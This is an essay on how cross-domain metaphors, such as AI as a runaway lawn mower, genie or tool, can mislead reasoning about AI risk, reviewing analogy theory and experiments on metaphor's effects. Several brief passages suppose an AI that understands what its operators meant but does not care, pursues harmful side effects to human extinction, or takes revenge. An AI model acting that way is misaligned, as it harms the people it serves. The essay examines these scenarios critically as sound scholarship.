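# Metaphor as a source of error in reasoning about AI risk

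## What a cross-domain metaphor is and when relying on one is an error

A cross-domain metaphor describes one kind of thing as if it were another, better-known kind, which encourages people to expect the first to resemble the second. People discussing artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such metaphors, comparing AI systems to machines that run amok, genies that obey commands literally, pupils, and evolving species. They use these comparisons to argue about AI risk, the possibility that AI systems will do grave harm, up to human extinction. Some of their conclusions would hold up without the comparison, while others depend on it entirely. The tools for distinguishing between them come mostly from linguistics, psychology, and the philosophy of science.

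Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but they reject one argument for expecting this. In that argument, an AI system carries out a task blindly until the work wipes out humanity as a side effect, and it never knows that anyone would have wanted something different. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), likens this AI to a runaway lawn mower. A mower runs over whatever is in front of it because it can't distinguish grass from a foot, and the argument assumes that an AI, being a machine too, is blind in the same way. But an AI that was good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators had meant, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear that it would not care.

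In this example, lawn mowers are the source of the metaphor (the familiar domain), and AI systems are the target (the less familiar domain to which people apply it). A carried-over inference is a conclusion about the target that someone reaches only because it is true of the source. Here, the carried-over inference is that the system will not know. The rest of the argument (that people will give AI systems very large tasks, and that large tasks can have deadly side effects) does not depend on the metaphor.

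### How a metaphor carries an inference

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the best-known case that metaphor matters to reasoning. They argued that metaphor organises thought and action, and that metaphorical wording follows from that. When arguing, English speakers talk of attacking a position, defending it and shooting down objections. They also treat the other person as an opponent, plan a strategy, and come away having won or lost. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture that sees argument as a dance, with the participants as performers who aim for balance. We would probably not recognise this as arguing.

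On this account, metaphors have built-in consequences. Money is a limited resource, so whoever thinks of time as money thinks of time as something that can run out. In a companion article, *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (1980), Lakoff and Johnson add that every metaphor emphasizes some aspects of its subject and obscures others, and that in general it "hides more than it highlights". Two of their examples are the mind as a machine ("I'm a little rusty today") and the mind as a brittle object ("His mind snapped"). A rusty machine can be made to run again but a snapped object stays broken, so the choice of metaphor already suggests whether the person will recover.

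The evidence in these works is mainly lists of idioms, which is a weakness. Following earlier criticism by John Vervaeke and John Kennedy, David Ritchie argues in *Argument is War – Or is it a Game of Chess?* (2003) that strategy, attack, defence and victory belong to chess as much as to war. If the same words fit two sources, the words alone cannot show which one a speaker has in mind, or whether the speaker has any in mind. Finding out whether metaphors shift people's judgments takes experiments. Similarly, the word "machine" in an essay about AI is poor evidence of how the writer reached a conclusion.

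In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an account of which facts people carry across when they compare two domains. She distinguishes attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). In her account, people first pair up the objects of the two domains, then drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, for example, nobody concludes that she is hot and gaseous. People prefer to keep relations that form a system connected by higher-order relations such as "causes", a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

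Gentner's main example is the comparison of the atom to the solar system, with the nucleus as the sun and the electron as a planet. The sun is both more massive than a planet and hotter than a planet. Grammatically these are the same sort of relation, yet people carry over only "more massive than", because mass belongs to the system that explains the orbit and heat does not. The equations show the system. For a planet (p) and the sun (s), with masses m, accelerations a, distance R and the gravitational constant G,

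F = G mₛ mₚ / R² = mₚ aₚ = mₛ aₛ

and for an electron (e) and a nucleus (n), with electric charges q and a constant k,

F = k qₙ qₑ / R² = mₑ aₑ = mₙ aₙ

A planet and the sun pull on each other equally hard, as do an electron and a nucleus, so in each pair the lighter body accelerates more. The sun barely moves while the planet orbits it. The nucleus is far heavier than the electron, so by the same reasoning it stays nearly still while the electron moves. This inference is sound because all its premises are also true of the atom.

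The solar-system metaphor for the atom leads to an error if we infer from it that an electron keeps to a definite path, as a planet does for billions of years under the sun's pull and its own motion. An electron is charged, and in classical physics a circling charge gives off energy. The University of Oxford's teaching page *Particles, Waves, and Paradoxes* explains that the electron would therefore drop to lower and lower orbits, radiating more each time, until it ended in the nucleus, so every atom in the universe should have collapsed long ago. The effect that prevents this collapse has no counterpart among the planets. The physicist Matt Strassler explains it by the uncertainty principle, which forbids an electron from having an exact position and an exact velocity at the same time. As the electron gets closer to the nucleus, its position becomes better defined and its velocity less so,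 which means it can never come to rest there.

The failed inference about the atom came from the solar system's forces and motions, which people are most inclined to carry over, rather than from a surface detail like the sun's colour. Part of what it predicted is true, since atoms are stable, but the stability of planetary orbits was a bad reason to believe it.

Gentner's rules describe which candidate inferences a comparison produces, and she calls their plausibility "a separate matter". Her later survey, *Analogy* (2025), lists the checks that must follow: the inferences must be structurally consistent, they must not contradict what people already know about the target, and, if the comparison has a purpose, they should be relevant to it.

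### Which likenesses count

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the properties compared in an analogy by whether the two things are known to share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates her scheme by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. Both have mass, so mass is part of the positive analogy. Colour is part of the negative analogy, because billiard balls have it and molecules do not. The neutral analogy consists of properties not yet settled, such as whether molecules scatter off one another as balls do. It is useful because it suggests what to investigate, but these properties may turn out not to be shared. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* recounts that Niels Bohr's early model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but its neutral analogies turned out to be negative when physicists applied it to atoms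 with more than one electron. Many arguments about future AI systems concern the neutral analogy, because nobody has examined those systems.

Counting likenesses is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because a likeness can make the conclusion less probable. The philosopher Paul Bartha gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Counting likenesses would therefore favour life on Mars today over life on Mars then, even though cold makes life less likely.

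Bartha's remedy is to look first at the source alone and ask what connects the shared features to the further feature that someone wants to carry over. That connection must be clear, and no critical difference may stop it from holding in the target. Hesse had set a similar requirement but insisted that the connection be causal, which Bartha thinks is too strict. His counterexample is Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Franklin noted that metal points attract the fluid and suggested that they might also attract lightning. He knew of no mechanism linking the twelve properties to this one, only that they occurred together, but the argument was still a good one. So the shared features should be ones that produce the further feature in the source, or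 at least reliably accompany it.

The lawn mower is a poor metaphor by this standard. Mowers and AI systems are both artefacts, both run on power, and both do jobs that people set them. But a mower is blind because it cannot represent what is in front of it, not because it has any of these features. A system capable of carrying out a plan on the scale of human extinction would have to represent a great deal. Gentner reports that people are mostly reminded of cases that resemble the present one on the surface, and much less often of cases that share only its structure, which helps explain why the mower comes to mind.

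### Metaphors, models and technical terms

Writers on AI use several kinds of comparison, which carry different risks. In Gentner's view, most metaphors are analogies, since they convey relations; a few convey an attribute, as when someone calls a tall woman a giraffe. In practice, metaphors differ from arguments by analogy in how openly people make the comparison. Someone arguing by analogy lists the similarities and states what is supposed to follow from them, so a critic can object to a specific step. A metaphor may be a single adverb, like "blindly" in the scenario above, and a reader can accept the inference without noticing it.

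A scientific model is a stand-in for its target that researchers build, test and correct. When engineers tow a 1:100 model of a ship through a tank, they use a complicated conversion, worked out separately, to estimate the ship's resistance from the model's. Multiplying by a hundred would give the wrong answer, because water resistance does not scale that way. Engineers can draw conclusions about the ship from the model because they know how the two differ. We have no such conversion for comparisons between AI and mowers, genies or children.

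Some technical terms contain metaphors that people no longer notice. In *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence* (1991), David West and Larry Travis, writing about their own field, observe that people can come to take a metaphor literally in two ways. Evidence may accumulate that the likeness is real, or people may repeat the phrase until they stop hearing it as a comparison, as happened with the planetary atom in American popular culture in the 1950s. West and Travis coin the word "paraphor" for the second kind of metaphor and warn that it makes related metaphors easier to accept. Someone who has stopped questioning "a computer is a kind of mind" will easily accept that computing is a kind of thinking and that matching patterns is a kind of seeing.

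The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whom West and Travis quote at length, wanted his colleagues to take "the mind computes" literally, because a theorist can evade the implications of a metaphor more easily than those of a literal claim. West and Travis partly agree, but they object to terms that have come to be treated as literal only through repeated use. A metaphorical origin therefore does not discredit a word. The relevant questions are what the word now means to the people who use it and whether their conclusions follow from that meaning.

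AI has many words of this sort, and a reader needs a few of them in their literal sense. A neural network, which owes its name to a loose likeness to brain cells, is a large set of adjustable numbers together with fixed arithmetic that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. Engineers do not choose the numbers one by one. They usually start from random values and apply gradient descent, a procedure that runs the network on examples, measures the error L in its outputs, calculates for each number w how L would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

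new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Training consists of repeating this update many times. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

Part of the further training is reinforcement learning. The model produces some behaviour, such as a solution to a mathematical problem. A person or a program gives it a numerical score, and the training procedure uses the score to adjust the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers call the score the reward, but the term does not imply that the model wants it. Generalisation is how a trained model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues, or tends towards, outcomes that its developers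 or users did not want. A system can be misaligned without malice, and whether or not it understands what they wanted.

### Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism

Two habits of comparison are common enough in thinking about AI to have names. Anthropomorphism is assuming without further argument that a non-human thing has human traits. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of people who expect future AIs to resent their unpaid labour and take revenge. They also propose the word "mechanomorphism" for the opposite habit, which is assuming without further argument that an AI is rigid, blind and unoriginal, like a stereotypical machine. Both definitions cover only assumptions made without further argument. A researcher who attributes a goal to an AI system after watching it get round one obstacle after another has given an argument, which should be judged on its merits.

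People on either side of the debate about danger can fall into either habit. The revenge story and the runaway mower are both alarming, though the first is anthropomorphic and the second mechanomorphic. Mechanomorphism can also make people underrate what a computer will do, as it seems to have done with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 1989 an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever be world champion. "A machine will always remain a machine", Kasparov replied, a tool to help the player prepare, and he spoke of intuition and imagination. In 1996 the IBM computer Deep Blue startled him in the first game of a match with a pawn sacrifice that he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the rematch in 1997.

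Deep Blue had no imagination in any ordinary sense. It searched through huge numbers of positions and judged each by a fairly simple formula. Kasparov was therefore right about the trait he carried over from tools. His mistake was to suppose that a player without imagination could not find imaginative moves, an assumption drawn from human players, who need imagination to find them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this anthropomorphism with an extra step. They admit to guessing at what Kasparov was thinking, and he may also have been extrapolating from the weak programs of the 1980s. But a few weak programs are little basis for saying "always" and "never", and the reason he gave was the nature of machines.

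### A test in four parts

These pieces make up a test for deciding when reliance on a metaphor is an error. It is one when all of the following hold:

1. The source has the feature in question.
2. Someone carries the feature over to the target.
3. The conclusion depends on it.
4. The target lacks the feature, or nothing shows that the target has it.

If the source never had the feature, the speaker has made a different mistake, about mowers or planets themselves. The second condition requires that someone actually argues from the metaphor, since a vivid word may be only decoration. The third can be tested by restating the argument in literal terms, without the metaphorical word, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The fourth covers a stronger and a weaker verdict. Sometimes evidence shows that the target differs from the source, as with the electron's orbit. More often with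 AI, nobody knows whether it differs, and the error is being more confident than the evidence allows.

The mower argument meets the first condition because mowers are blind. It also meets the third, because without the word "blindly" nothing in the argument shows that the system would fail to know what people wanted. The evidence that it meets the second is weaker than it looks, since Yudkowsky and Soares present the scenario without naming anyone who holds it. On the fourth, they have a good argument that an AI skilled at predicting the world in general would know what people want. But that argument doesn't cover a system that is superb at, say, chemistry and poor at understanding people, and such a system might do enormous damage through something like ignorance. The comparison with a mower therefore gives no reason to expect a blind AI, but this doesn't show that a blind AI is impossible,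 or that one that knows what people want will be indifferent to it. The claim about indifference needs separate evidence.

The test does not apply when someone uses a metaphor only to decide what to investigate, and even a poor metaphor may be useful for that. Franklin ended his list of similarities with "Let the experiment be made." Charles Darwin, in a letter that Bartha quotes, said that the analogy with breeding domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and then asked whether the hypothesis explained the facts. Both men used a comparison to choose what to investigate, but neither rested his conclusion on it.

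### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if an argument fails on all four counts, the belief it supported may be true. Concluding that it is false would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by where it came from when its origin has no bearing on whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have discovered the ring shape of the benzene molecule in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is evidence neither for the ring nor against it, as the Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out, so chemists had to test the idea.

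However, a claim's origins are not always irrelevant. In an earlier essay, *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky finds the idea of the fallacy strange at first sight, because people constantly judge claims by the process behind them. Someone who trusts Deep Blue's advice on a chess move can't check the search by hand, but trusts it because they know how the program searches. Kevin Klement works out the logic in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002). If a reliable process produced a belief, the belief is probably true, but a belief from an unreliable process is not necessarily false. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time, so learning that a friend got an opinion from one shows that the friend has no justification for it, but not whether it is true. The opinion's origin would show that it is probably false only if the process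 were wrong more often than right.

Someone who discovers that a belief came from a metaphor should judge it by whatever other evidence there is. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of the Nazi campaign against smoking in *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). The campaign's origin is no argument against smoking bans, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. A person whose only ground for a belief was a metaphor has no such evidence and should become less sure. This applies equally to someone who fears AI because mowers are blind and to someone who dismisses the fear because a machine is only a tool.

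Klement allows an exception that matters for AI. An astrologer's very detailed prediction is probably wrong, because it can fail in so many ways. Metaphors also tend to supply detail. "AI systems will do serious harm" is a broad claim that can easily be true even if someone reached it through a poor comparison. "AI systems will rise up because they resent working without pay" specifies an emotion, a grievance and a response, all taken from human life. If only the comparison with humans supports these details, the prediction is very unlikely to come true as stated.

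## Experiments on how metaphor affects reasoning

Psychologists test whether people reason from the metaphors they use, such as the "flow" of electricity, by giving them different metaphors for the same thing and comparing the conclusions they reach. This research bears on two claims that are easily confused: that an analogy people have learned shapes how they work out problems, and that a single metaphorical word in a text shifts readers' opinions. Small studies support the first claim fairly directly. Much larger experiments on the second have found slight effects, which have not always appeared.

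### Electricity as water or as a crowd

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, studied two ways beginners picture an electric circuit. In the water picture, the battery is a pump or a raised tank, the wire is a pipe, and a resistor (a component that hinders the current) is a narrow stretch of pipe. In the crowd picture, the current is a mass of people or animals hurrying down a corridor, and a resistor is a gate. Both pictures fit Ohm's law, I = V/R, in which the current I rises with the voltage V (the push) and falls with the resistance R.

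The metaphors lead to different predictions when a circuit has two batteries or two resistors, which can be connected one after the other (in series) or side by side (in parallel).

| Added to a simple circuit | Current | Why one picture should help |
|---|---|---|
| Second battery in series | Doubles | Water: stacking two tanks doubles the height of the water, and so the pressure |
| Second battery in parallel | Stays the same | Water: a tank beside the first makes the water no higher |
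| Second resistor in series | Halves | Either: everything must pass two obstacles |
| Second resistor in parallel | Doubles | Crowd: a second gate beside the first lets twice as many through |

People who think of electricity as water tend to see two parallel resistors as two obstacles and expect less current. One interviewee made this mistake while thinking of pipes. When the experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd instead, the interviewee soon worked out that two gates would let through twice as many people as one. Problems like these make a good test because people can't answer them just by knowing the vocabulary of water, such as "pressure" and "flow".

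In the first experiment, 36 students who knew little physics compared the circuits and then reported which picture they had used. Seven had used water throughout and understood how tanks behave, and eight had used a moving crowd. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries and the crowd group did better on resistors. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Gentner and Gentner report that their result met this threshold, but their figure, F(1,13) = 4.53, is just below the 4.67 required. The students also chose their own pictures, so perhaps those who already understood resistors found the crowd more natural.

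The second experiment dealt with that problem by teaching each of 18 people one analogy for electric current. Seven learned about mice running through gates while a loudspeaker urged them on, six about water driven by a pump, and five about water from a reservoir. When asked about parallel resistors, the mouse group said 93 per cent of the time that the current would be at least as high as with one resistor, against 58 per cent for the pump group and 70 per cent for the reservoir group. This scoring was lenient because it accepted "the same" as an answer, when the current is in fact higher. On another task, which counted only "higher", the figures were 71 per cent for the mouse group, 50 for the pump group and 40 for the reservoir group, and these differences were not significant.

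Contrary to the prediction, the reservoir group did poorly on parallel batteries, answering only 40 per cent of the questions about their voltage correctly, against 64 per cent for the mouse group. To find out why, Gentner and Gentner tested what people knew about water, and the reservoir group answered only 35 per cent of the questions about its flow correctly. Most of the group did not know that a second tank beside the first adds no pressure, so they could not apply this to batteries. This explains why the reservoir picture did not help, but not why the mouse group did so well, since that group scored no better on questions about its own picture.

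People can carry over only what they believe about the source of an analogy. Someone who misunderstands water may therefore draw wrong conclusions about electricity, even if the analogy between the two is good.

### Medical students and the failing heart

Beginners with a one-page description are a long way from people who have used an analogy throughout their training. Medical students are closer. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, held open-ended discussions with students who had already taken the relevant courses, and traced several common mistakes to analogies. They list eight ways in which an analogy can mislead:

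1. A feature of the source has consequences that do not hold in the target. Teachers compare blood vessels to household pipes, which are rigid. Students know that vessels stretch, but still treat everything that opposes the flow of blood as if it were the resistance of a narrow pipe.
2. The source lacks something important. Water pressure in a house is steady, so students forget that each heartbeat has to accelerate the blood.
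3. Students give the target a feature that only the source has. A single muscle fibre pulls less hard if it is stretched too far, and students wrongly expect the living heart to pump less when it is very full.
4. The two differ in a detail that nobody thinks to check. Fibres of skeletal muscle always work at full activation, whereas the activation of heart muscle varies.
5. The analogy describes how something looks but leaves out its cause. A failing heart resembles a baggy balloon, so students conclude that stretching made it fail.
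6. The analogy is at the wrong scale. Teachers use soap bubbles to explain the air sacs of the lung, but the relevant process happens inside the bubble's thin wall.
7. A technical term has an everyday meaning. The "compliance" of a vessel is its stretchiness, but some students imagine the vessel giving way to the blood or obeying the nerves.
8. A loose description has the wrong associations. Teachers call the flow between heartbeats "run-off", which suggests passive seepage, although the stretched arteries are recoiling and pushing the blood along.

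Several of these mistakes reinforce one another in the students' account of heart failure. A heart fails because the processes that activate its muscle break down, and the enlargement follows. Students think the stretching comes first. As a heart fills, it pumps more blood, up to a plateau. The graph for a stretched muscle fibre looks similar but falls after the plateau. Students add this fall to the heart's graph and conclude that a failing heart has stretched too far, so that it pumps less, fills up further and stretches more. This seems to explain why failing hearts are enlarged. Spiro and colleagues found the same error among some physicians and in some medical textbooks.

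They also report that students remembered mainly the analogy even when teachers and textbooks explained where it failed. They propose adding further analogies, each chosen to correct a fault in the earlier ones. Their example is how a muscle fibre contracts. A rowing crew illustrates the many tiny arms that produce the force, but it wrongly suggests that they all pull in unison and it misrepresents the overall movement. Two crews facing each other in one boat show that the force is directed towards the middle. But oars slip through water, whereas the arms in a muscle grip something and draw it in, so the next image is a turnbuckle, a threaded fitting that pulls two rods together. A woven finger trap then shows why the fibre can stretch only so far, and a galley whose master calls out which rowers should row shows that only some of the arms work at any moment. Students keep all these images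 in mind and use whichever suits the question.

Spiro and colleagues had not completed a formal test of this method when they wrote. Their evidence about the mistakes is also limited, because they give no counts in this paper and had no comparison group that had learned about circulation without the plumbing analogy. Some students might have made the same mistakes anyway, because circulation is hard to understand. But the content of the errors suggests that the analogy contributed, since students who treat all opposition to blood flow as pipe resistance are making the mistake we would expect from someone reasoning about plumbing.

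### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that one word can shift opinion comes from experiments that the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published in 2011 and 2013. People read a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. The report called crime a beast for some readers and a virus for others. Thibodeau and Boroditsky expected readers of the beast version to want to catch and cage criminals, and readers of the virus version to want to treat the causes of crime. Most participants in the first experiment favoured enforcement whichever version they read, but the share was higher among those who read the beast version.

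The difference persisted when the two versions differed in only one word. It disappeared when people saw "beast" or "virus" separately before a neutral report, and when the metaphor came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the word influences how people interpret what they read next. In the report, the word was followed by statements that the city had been "in good shape" and that its "defense systems have weakened", which suit an infection as well as an attack.

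In the 2013 experiments, people chose from five policies. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted three as enforcement (more street patrols, longer prison sentences and neighbourhood watch programmes) and two as reform (better education, and jobs and welfare). The effect sizes were w = 0.17 and w = 0.15, between the conventional values for a small effect (0.1) and a medium one (0.3). Here w = √(χ²/N), where N is the number of people and χ² measures how far their choices depart from those expected if the metaphor made no difference.

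Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They added a version that called crime simply a "problem", and versions without the later phrases that might reinforce the metaphor. None of the experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three were too small to detect a small effect reliably, so Steen and colleagues made the fourth much larger. In the two experiments that also asked people's views beforehand, reading any version made them more favourable to enforcement. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States.

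Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people's understanding of neighbourhood watch programmes had changed. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), the programmes' average rating fell from 59 among 35 people in 2011 to 37 among 242 people in 2014, while the ratings of the other four policies hardly moved. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment with 526 people and combined it with the comparable part of Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment, for a total of 876 people. When they counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, 54 per cent of those who read the beast metaphor and 61 per cent of those who read the virus metaphor chose enforcement, the opposite of the prediction. When they counted it as reform, the figures were 34 and 30 per cent, as predicted.

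The data do show that the choice of word made some difference. The pattern of choices among the five policies differed between the two groups (p = .003, w = 0.14), and this comparison doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the policies. It is much less clear that people reasoned from the metaphor as the theory predicts. Neighbourhood watch accounted for most of the difference, chosen by 32 per cent of the virus readers and 20 per cent of the beast readers. Jobs and welfare, which people had rated as the policy most typical of reform, was slightly more popular among the beast readers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also reclassified neighbourhood watch after seeing Steen and colleagues' data, although the new ratings give them an independent reason for doing so. A direct comparison of the 34 and 30 per cent gives p ≈ .16, and the difference is significant only in a statistical model that adjusts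 for factors such as age and political party. An automatic procedure selected that model from many candidates, which tends to make results look stronger than they are.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky left out the disputed policy in a further experiment, in which 521 people chose between street patrols and education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 per cent of those who read about crime as a beast and 53.4 per cent of those who read about it as a virus. The reported result is significant but small (p = .039, w = 0.09), and it comes from testing whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives p ≈ .08. Political party made a much larger difference, as 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols.

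Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, returned to the original open question, asking 115 people what Addison should do. They report a successful replication (p = .034), but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. They also left out the 26 per cent of people who proposed equal amounts of enforcement and reform. When they included these people, as the original procedure required, the difference was no longer significant. FORRT, a network of researchers that promotes reproducible science, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry for *Metaphors We Think With*, the 2011 paper, lists only this German study, as a success, and so omits most of the dispute.

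The two sides also disagree about what to compare a metaphor with. Steen and colleagues treated "problem" as neutral. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people how severe each word made crime seem, on a scale of about 100 points, and "problem" scored 58, against 80 for "beast" and 78 for "virus". "Horrific problem" scored 81, but people found it a much more ordinary phrase than either metaphor. So replacing a metaphor with literal wording usually also changes how severe or how ordinary the description seems. This matters for experiments on persuasion, but it matters less when we restate an argument literally to check its logic, because alarming wording doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

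### Averages across many experiments

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give a better idea of metaphor's typical effect than one disputed pair of words does. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found that metaphorical messages changed attitudes slightly more than literal ones, with an average correlation of r = 0.07. Van Stee's later meta-analysis, of studies from 2001 to 2015, found an average correlation of r = 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.12.

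A correlation of 0 would mean that the metaphor made no difference, and a correlation of 1 that it explained all the differences in people's attitudes. With a correlation of 0.09, if 100 people read a metaphorical message and another 100 read a literal one, about 54 of the 100 who agreed most would have read the metaphor and 46 the literal version. The metaphor accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes (0.09² ≈ 0.008). An effect this small could matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people, but it explains very little about why any one person holds a view.

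Sopory and Dillard found that the correlation rose to 0.42 when a message used a single new metaphor early, did not extend it, and dealt with a familiar subject. In the same imaginary experiment, the split would be roughly 70 to 30. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that metaphors may have more influence in ordinary life than in their experiments, because people repeat and elaborate them. They may be right, but the largest effects in Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis came from metaphors that were not elaborated.

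In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (2019), Brugman and colleagues combined 91 effects from experiments on political texts, with 34,783 participants in total. They separated metaphorical words, such as "battle" in an article about politics, from metaphorical concepts, such as covering an election as a contest by reporting who is ahead, even without sporting vocabulary. Both shifted people's views, but concepts had the larger effect. This fits the idea that metaphors work through thought more than through wording. But an article about who is ahead also gives readers different information from one about the candidates' policies, so some of its effect may have nothing to do with metaphor. The original beast and virus experiments could not count towards this average because they had no non-metaphorical version.

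More recent experiments have also had mixed results. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (2021) compared people who were given a description of the pandemic as a war with people who were given a neutral one. Overall, the two groups were about equally likely to choose warlike responses, but the metaphor influenced right-wing participants and people who got their news from social networks or independent channels. In *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination* (2022), a metaphor made no difference to whether people agreed with an argument (p = .956), but it changed how understandable they found it. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on metaphor and other choices of wording, and concluded that these can be powerful but that their effects "are not inevitable". A broader review, *Framing social policy preferences* (2026), covers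 experiments on how the presentation of a social policy, with or without metaphor, affects support for it. About 30 per cent of the studies found a clear effect, 9 per cent found none, and most had mixed results.

### What carries over to experts

The participants in the crime experiments were mostly online workers judging an imaginary city, and Steen and colleagues excluded anyone who spent more than a minute on the text. Someone who has studied a subject for years has much more to reason from than one word, and there is some evidence that knowledge protects people from a metaphor's influence. In the second of two experiments in *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (2023), describing fraud as an enemy rather than an "issue" made it seem more severe, but only to people with no previous experience of such fraud. The crime experiments therefore don't show that a word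 like "alien" or "tool" has swayed AI researchers.

The studies of electricity and the heart are a better guide, because the people in them used an analogy to work something out. Experts do this too. In a Nobel lecture, the physicist Sheldon Glashow said that one reason for proposing a fourth quark, a then-unknown particle, was to preserve an analogy between two families of particles. Experimenters found evidence of the particle in 1974. But analogies can also mislead experts, since some physicians and textbook writers shared the heart-failure error. Other beliefs had developed around that analogy and made it more convincing, which might happen to anyone who builds on a metaphor for years. None of these experiments followed experts for that long, so how often this happens is unknown.

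Physicists could test their metaphors by looking for the quark, and physiologists could test theirs by examining heart muscle. AI researchers can test a metaphor against the systems they have, but not against systems that nobody has built. This also limits Spiro and colleagues' remedy. They could choose a turnbuckle metaphor to correct the rowing crew metaphor because they already knew how muscle works. Comparing several metaphors for a future AI system can show where their predictions conflict, but not which prediction is right.

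## How descriptions of AI affect public and policy opinion

What people learn about AI has had clearer effects on their opinions than the wording used to describe it. Many critics object to headlines in which a chatbot "wants" something or "schemes", because they assume that readers will attribute the rest of human psychology to the chatbot and end up with false hopes or fears. Researchers have now tested this with AI as the subject, rather than crime or vaccination. In the closest test so far, changing only the wording hardly moved average opinion. Law is a special case, because lawyers openly argue by analogy and a successful comparison can determine which rules apply.

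### Which metaphors people choose

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of twelve months, in samples that matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. A program grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors.

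Tools and brains were the most common metaphors, at about 10 per cent each, followed by search engines (9 per cent), assistants and robots (8 per cent each) and computers (7 per cent). Genies and children had 4 per cent each, animals 2 per cent, gods 1 per cent and thieves 0.5 per cent. The genie group also included wizards and fortune-tellers, and people who chose these metaphors mostly had AI's seemingly magical abilities in mind. But in arguments about AI risk, the genie usually stands for a servant that obeys the letter of a wish, so readers can't tell from the word alone which inference a speaker is drawing.

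Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor was by having a language model compare pronouns. "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. By this measure, human-like metaphors became 34 per cent more common over the period. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while those with computers and search engines became less common. The metaphors also came to suggest more warmth and slightly less competence.

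People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than others did, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Demographics, the date and how often people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 per cent, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6. The survey recorded each person's metaphor and attitude at the same time, so it can't establish which produced the other. Someone who already distrusts AI companies for using artists' work without permission may call AI a thief for that reason.

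### Same information, different verbs

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Of these, 718 read one of four packets of articles, each seven or eight pages long. Two packets covered language models and two covered recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. One packet on each topic used human-like language, and the other gave the same information without it. For example, participants read either that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". To remove the human-like language, the researchers replaced verbs that suit people and rewrote sentences so that people used the AI instead of the AI acting by itself.

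Participants answered questions on 13 outcomes before and after reading. The outcomes covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues compared the change in opinion among readers of the human-like texts with the change among readers of the plain ones. The difference on loss of control was about 0.03 points on a five-point scale, by their figures.

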